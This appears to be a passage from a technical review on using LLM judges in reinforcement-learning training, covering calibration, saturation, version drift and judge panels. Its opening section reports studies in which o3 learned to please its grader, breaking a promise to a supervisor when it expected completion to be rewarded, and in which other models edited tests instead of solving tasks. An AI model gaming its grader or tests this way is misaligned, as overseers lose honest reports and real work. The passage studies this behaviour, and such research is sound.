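To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

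During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences on 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

The largest effect came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. These are the rates at which each version broke its promise:

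| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version would look very honest in a test where it expected the grader to reward honesty, but its honesty depended heavily on that expectation. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

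The method also identified models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In the model based on GPT-OSS-120B, the grader's preference between two ways of building a list changed the share of programs using each by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

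The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the models didn't always recall the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary how strict the grader was, so we don't know whether harsh or generous scoring makes a model more likely to please its grader.

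### Does a strictly judged model mark strictly?

The most direct test of whether a model has adopted its judge's severity would be to have it mark other work and see whether training with a harsh or generous judge had made it harsher or more generous. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Models can learn a marking standard from examples of marking, as Habibullah and colleagues' fine-tuned exam judges did. But a policy is usually trained to answer questions rather than mark answers. GRPO also cancels any offset applied equally to all scores, so a policy trained with it could learn severity only from something that changes the advantages, such as a high cut-off or extra harshness towards one kind of fault.

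Researchers could test whether a model takes over its judge's standards by training two copies of it on verdicts from the same judge, with a low passing cutoff for one copy and a high cutoff for the other. Both copies would mark the same anchor set before and after training, using the same neutral prompt. If the high-cutoff copy then gave the same work lower marks than the other copy did, it would have taken over some of the judge's severity. The anchor set should include faults that didn't appear in training, because a model might become stricter only about the faults its judge had punished. The test would also need several runs with each cutoff.

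*JudgeProfile* (2026) allows a more detailed comparison of standards by estimating how much weight a judge gives to different attributes of an answer when choosing between answers. Researchers could estimate these weights for the judge, and for the model before and after training, then check whether the model's weights moved towards the judge's. The method assumes that a judge's weights are fixed, though *JudgeProfile* notes that they may depend on the question.

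A model might mark strictly to please a checker it expects to be strict, so even a clear shift in its marking wouldn't prove that it had adopted its judge's standard. Researchers could test for this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by giving one copy of the model documents that describe a strict checker and another copy documents that describe a generous one. If the model had adopted its judge's standard, the two copies should still give the same marks.

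## How severity is corrected before and during training

An anchor set could show whether a trained model marks strictly. Developers can also use one before training, to measure the judge and correct its scores. The right correction depends on what is wrong with them:

| Problem | Remedy | What the remedy can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Add a constant estimated from anchors | Improve the ranking |
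| Wrong slope | Rescale the scores with a straight line | Recover differences lost to noise or rounding |
| Saturation | Have the judge compare answers with each other | Show that every answer in a group is bad |
| Differential severity | Check and correct each kind of work separately | Cover kinds of work missing from the anchors |
| Noise | Average several scores | Remove any of the other problems |

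The table omits instructions telling the judge to be stricter or milder because their effects are so hard to predict. Fine-tuning the judge on human marks is more dependable, and in Habibullah and colleagues' exams it also made harsh prompts nearly harmless. Like frame-of-reference training for human raters, it teaches a standard through examples.

### Three ways to calibrate scores

Suppose human markers and a judge have scored the same 100 anchor essays out of 1,000. The human marks average 600 with a standard deviation of 100, and the judge's average 450 with a standard deviation of 50. The judge then gives a new essay 500. We can convert this score in three ways:

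- Mean offset: add the difference between the two averages (150), which gives 650.
- Linear equating: the judge's 500 is one standard deviation above its average, so the essay gets the mark one standard deviation above the human average, which is 700.
- Equipercentile: match the ranks. If both 500 and a human mark of 730 rank above 88% of the anchors, the essay gets 730.

With GRPO, the first two conversions matter mainly when there is a pass mark, when some answers get a fixed reward, or when different judges score different answers in the same group.

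Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Portuguese essays by repeatedly drawing 100 anchors and measuring the errors on 400 other essays. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) averaged over the twelve judges, and the effect on Nova Lite's verdicts at a pass mark of 600:

| Calibration | Typical error (points out of 1,000) | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
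| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Ten anchors were enough for the offset method to reduce the error to 167. The difference between the offset and linear methods could be due to chance. Nova Lite's wrong verdicts fell from 57% of essays to 26%, a large improvement but still far too many for an exam. Calibration corrects the judge's general strictness, but not its disagreements with the human markers about particular essays.

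The figures suggest that the equipercentile method did poorly because it gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human marks. Sunkavalli instead attributes the result to overfitting, meaning that the method followed chance patterns in the anchors. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 and an average correlation with the judges' scores of about .515. A method that matches the average and spread will therefore have a typical error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − .515)) = 177, however many anchors it has. A least-squares line, which pulls scores towards the average when the judge is unreliable, has an error of about 180 × √(1 − .515²) = 154. These values almost exactly match the reported errors of 178 for the equipercentile method and 154 for Sunkavalli's linear method, so the linear method was probably a least-squares line.

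If so, the methods serve different purposes. A least-squares line gives the smallest errors on individual essays, partly by compressing the scores. In the example, if the correlation were .5, it would turn the judge's 500 into 650 rather than 700. Equipercentile calibration reproduces the human distribution of marks but makes larger errors on individual essays.

The equipercentile method did much better on five-point scales. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets. An equipercentile version that updates with each new anchor came first overall and cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. A five-point scale has only four boundaries to estimate, so it needs fewer anchors. With more anchors, a flexible method can also do well on a continuous scale. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear correction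 was the better choice with 100 anchors, but a method that reshapes the whole distribution did better on every measure with 1,500.

These corrections don't make a judge better at telling good work from bad. Across Subasic and colleagues' tests, the median rank correlation with human scores was .494 both before and after calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) shows how calibrated scores can mislead. The researchers used 32 recorded conversations between people to put several judges on one scale, then applied the same calibration to calls in which people booked or changed flights. The average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But most of the judges were no better at picking the more successful of two calls than always picking the shorter one, which was right 65% of the time.

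### When the judge changes

Calibration stops being valid when a provider updates the judge. Sunkavalli proposes keeping 20 essays, having the old and new versions score them, and testing whether the average difference is zero. This test would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time and raise false alarms about 5% of the time.

Twenty essays are enough to detect only large changes between model versions. The differences between versions on individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays is uncertain by roughly 10 to 23 points. That is precise enough to detect the 133-point fall in marks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but detecting the 19-point change between the two Opus versions takes about 100 essays. Tracking kappa instead of the average mark would detect the Sonnet change only 77% of the time with 20 essays.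 Recalibrating Sonnet 4.6 on 100 anchors removes the fall on average, and a single recalibration would usually be accurate to within 13 points.

Updating a judge model may cause worse problems than a change in average severity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small became more lenient on average between versions 3.1 and 3.2, but the new version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and calibration cannot separate proposals with identical scores.

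Gemma's new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so adding a constant to its scores can't correct both. Even a straight line fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

Zhang and Yang therefore propose asking three questions in order, using about 200 scores of anchor proposals:

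1. Does the new judge give more than half the work the same score, or barely separate sound proposals from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Does its ranking differ from the old judge's by more than a judge's ranking differs when it scores the same work twice? If so, rescore all the work or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of pass/fail decisions change? If so, calibrate.

They set these limits partly by convention, after seeing much of their data. They then applied the limits to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the test indicated that calibration was needed. On a larger set of proposals, calibration reduced the share of changed decisions from 33% to 19%. The anchors need to resemble the work the judge will score, because the new Mistral version could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

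### Comparing answers to avoid saturation

If two answers both score 10 out of 10, any calibration will leave them tied, so the judge has to look for the difference between them. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine translation. Its judge reads up to four translations of a text together, writes a comparison, ranks them and gives scores that match the ranking.

The models gave fewer top scores when they compared translations. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations when it read them one at a time and 22–40% when it compared them. For DeepSeek-R1, the shares fell from 19–47% to 3–13%. Gemini's average accuracy at ordering pairs also rose from 56% to 70%, and from 51% to 89% on texts full of idioms and slang.

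Yang and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5-7B translation model, using either their comparing judge or one that scored translations individually. Both judges started from Qwen2.5-7B too. GPT-OSS-120B scored the results out of 100:

| Judge used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Scores translations individually | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
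| Compares translations | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The two judges were about equally useful for translation into English. For the other languages, the model trained with the judge that scored translations individually tended to write English instead of the requested language, and that judge's rewards soon approached the maximum. The judge also gave high scores to text in the wrong language, so saturation alone doesn't explain this failure. A judge that compares translations can detect this fault if at least one of them is in the right language.

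Under comparative scoring, the best translation in a group gets the highest score even when all of them are bad. GRPO has the same limitation with any judge, but comparative scores cause an extra problem when part of the reward is fixed. For example, a developer who always gives 0.3 points for "I don't know" needs scores that mean the same thing from one group to the next.

### Correcting severity towards particular kinds of work

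Correcting differential severity requires anchors from each kind of work. A regression can then estimate several effects at once. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a model that estimates how much a score depends on the work itself, the judge, the length of the answer and whether the judge is scoring its own output. If long answers get three points more than comparable short ones, a developer can subtract three points from them. The paper's demonstrations use simulated data, so they don't show how well the correction works with real judges.

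Such a correction is also less reliable during training than in an exam, because the policy's answers change as it trains. The policy may start to write answers of 2,000 words, and if the longest anchor has 500, we don't know how the judge treats them. The developer would then have to collect new anchors and estimate the effect again.

Changing the scoring procedure can reduce some distortions without anchors. Sunkavalli had six judges score each of five criteria in a separate call instead of scoring all five together. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median correlation roughly halved, from .31 to .16.

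### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* may also make a lenient judge harder to exploit. At each training step, it randomly leaves out about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, so a formulaic summary that satisfies "well organised" earns nothing for doing so when that criterion is missing.

To see whether this helped, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training rewards, while Sonnet, the stronger judge, served as a check. When Qwen3-8B trained on medical questions with full rubrics, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's scores peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

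The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the growing gap between their scores, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by a constant. That is true if the bias adds a constant to the scores, but a constant difference in pass marks can create a growing gap. Suppose one judge passes answers of quality 4 or above and the other requires 8. If every answer improves from 3 to 6, the first judge's pass rate rises from 0% to 100% and the second's stays at zero, so the gap grows even though the policy has improved. However, better answers can't lower the stricter judge's pass rate, so the decline in the stronger judge's score is better evidence of exploitation than the gap.

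Random removal slowed the decline but did not stop it. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model was:

| Criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points with full rubrics. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better than choosing them independently, since a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion can otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers made the medical result worse (27.0%). Each setting had only one run. The method leaves the judge as lenient as before, so it protects the policy from only some of the effects of that leniency.

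### More calls and more judges

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls removes noise, but most judges have little noise. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve judges reached a self-consistency of .80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Even with three calls per essay, the best judge came closer to the human marks than a second human rater did on only one of the four English essay sets.

Random errors may also be the kind that training tolerates best. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers, which also reverses every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 80% − 20% = 60% of its correct value, so it still has the correct sign. The trained model scored within 0.01 of the 0.89 it reached with correct results,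 although a loss of about 0.03 is within the uncertainty.

Replacing the tests with an AI judge lowered the model's best score more, from 0.90 with the real tests to 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These are single runs, and the judges differed both in how often they were wrong and in which programs they got wrong. But calling a judge repeatedly would not correct it if it misreads the same kind of program every time.

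Different judges can correct each other, but not where their errors overlap, as in Yue and Vance's vote of five. We can estimate how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth from the average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between pairs of models was .391, which makes the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .391) = 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1 / .391 = 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member did better than the panel (84.2% against 77.7%).

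More accurate judges can share more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of .56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on a small set of trusted examples.

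Averaging scores from a panel of judges doesn't remove severity that the judges share. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges were stricter than the Portuguese markers, so their average score was also stricter. Liu and colleagues' two-judge method ignores answers on which the judges disagree, but this leaves the errors that both judges make.

### Auditing a training judge

A developer can combine these checks before training begins. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to train a medical model with GRPO, using a judge that scores answers from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more earns a reward of 1, a lower score earns 0, and "I don't know" always earns 0.3.

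The untrained model writes eight answers to each of 50 questions, and doctors score all 400 to create an anchor set. The doctors' scores average 6.3 and the judge's average 5.1, with a similar spread. This offset won't cancel in training because the reward depends on a pass mark, so the developer adds 1.2 points to each of the judge's scores.

The developer then looks at the rewards within each group. In 20 of the 50 groups, all eight answers get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. In six of these groups the doctors' scores were also similar, but in the other 14 they differed by at least three points. For groups like those 14, the developer could have the judge compare the answers directly.

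Next, the developer counts an answer as good if the doctors gave it at least 6, and compares this with the judge's corrected verdicts:

| Kind of answer | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases, specific advice | 6 of 120 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Common diseases, vague advice | 2 of 20 (10%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Rare diseases | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
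| All | 32 of 180 (18%) | 48 of 220 (22%) |

The separate rows show two serious problems that are not visible in the totals, where the judge is right 80% of the time and appears only slightly lenient. The judge accepts most bad answers that are vague, and a policy can be vague about any question. The judge also rejects most good answers about rare diseases. If "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, the policy should answer a question about a rare disease only if it is more than (0.3 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 71% sure. For specific advice about common diseases, the threshold is 24%.

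Adding more points to every score would let some more good answers about rare diseases pass, but it would also let even more vague answers pass. The developer could instead rewrite the rubric to require a named treatment and give the judge reference answers about rare diseases. These changes need testing on fresh answers, because the developer may have fitted them too closely to the first 400 answers. Estimates for small categories are also rough. With only 40 good answers about rare diseases, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

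During training, the judge rescores the original anchors at regular intervals. *Who Drifted* explains that a lasting shift in these scores must come from the judge, because the anchor answers and the doctors' scores never change. The anchors don't show how the policy has changed, so doctors or a stronger judge also need to mark samples of the policy's new answers.

After training, doctors mark 400 answers from the trained model, and the developer fills in the same table. Suppose vague answers have risen from 20% to 60% of all answers, while the judge's error rates in each row have stayed the same. If three-quarters of the vague answers are still bad, false accepts of vague answers have risen from 9% to 27% of all answers. The doctors should also compare answers from before and after training without using the rubric, in case the model has acquired faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

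The developer also counts refusals by topic. If the model now says "I don't know" to most questions about rare diseases, the developer can block that phrase, as Yue and Vance did, to find out whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped giving the answers.
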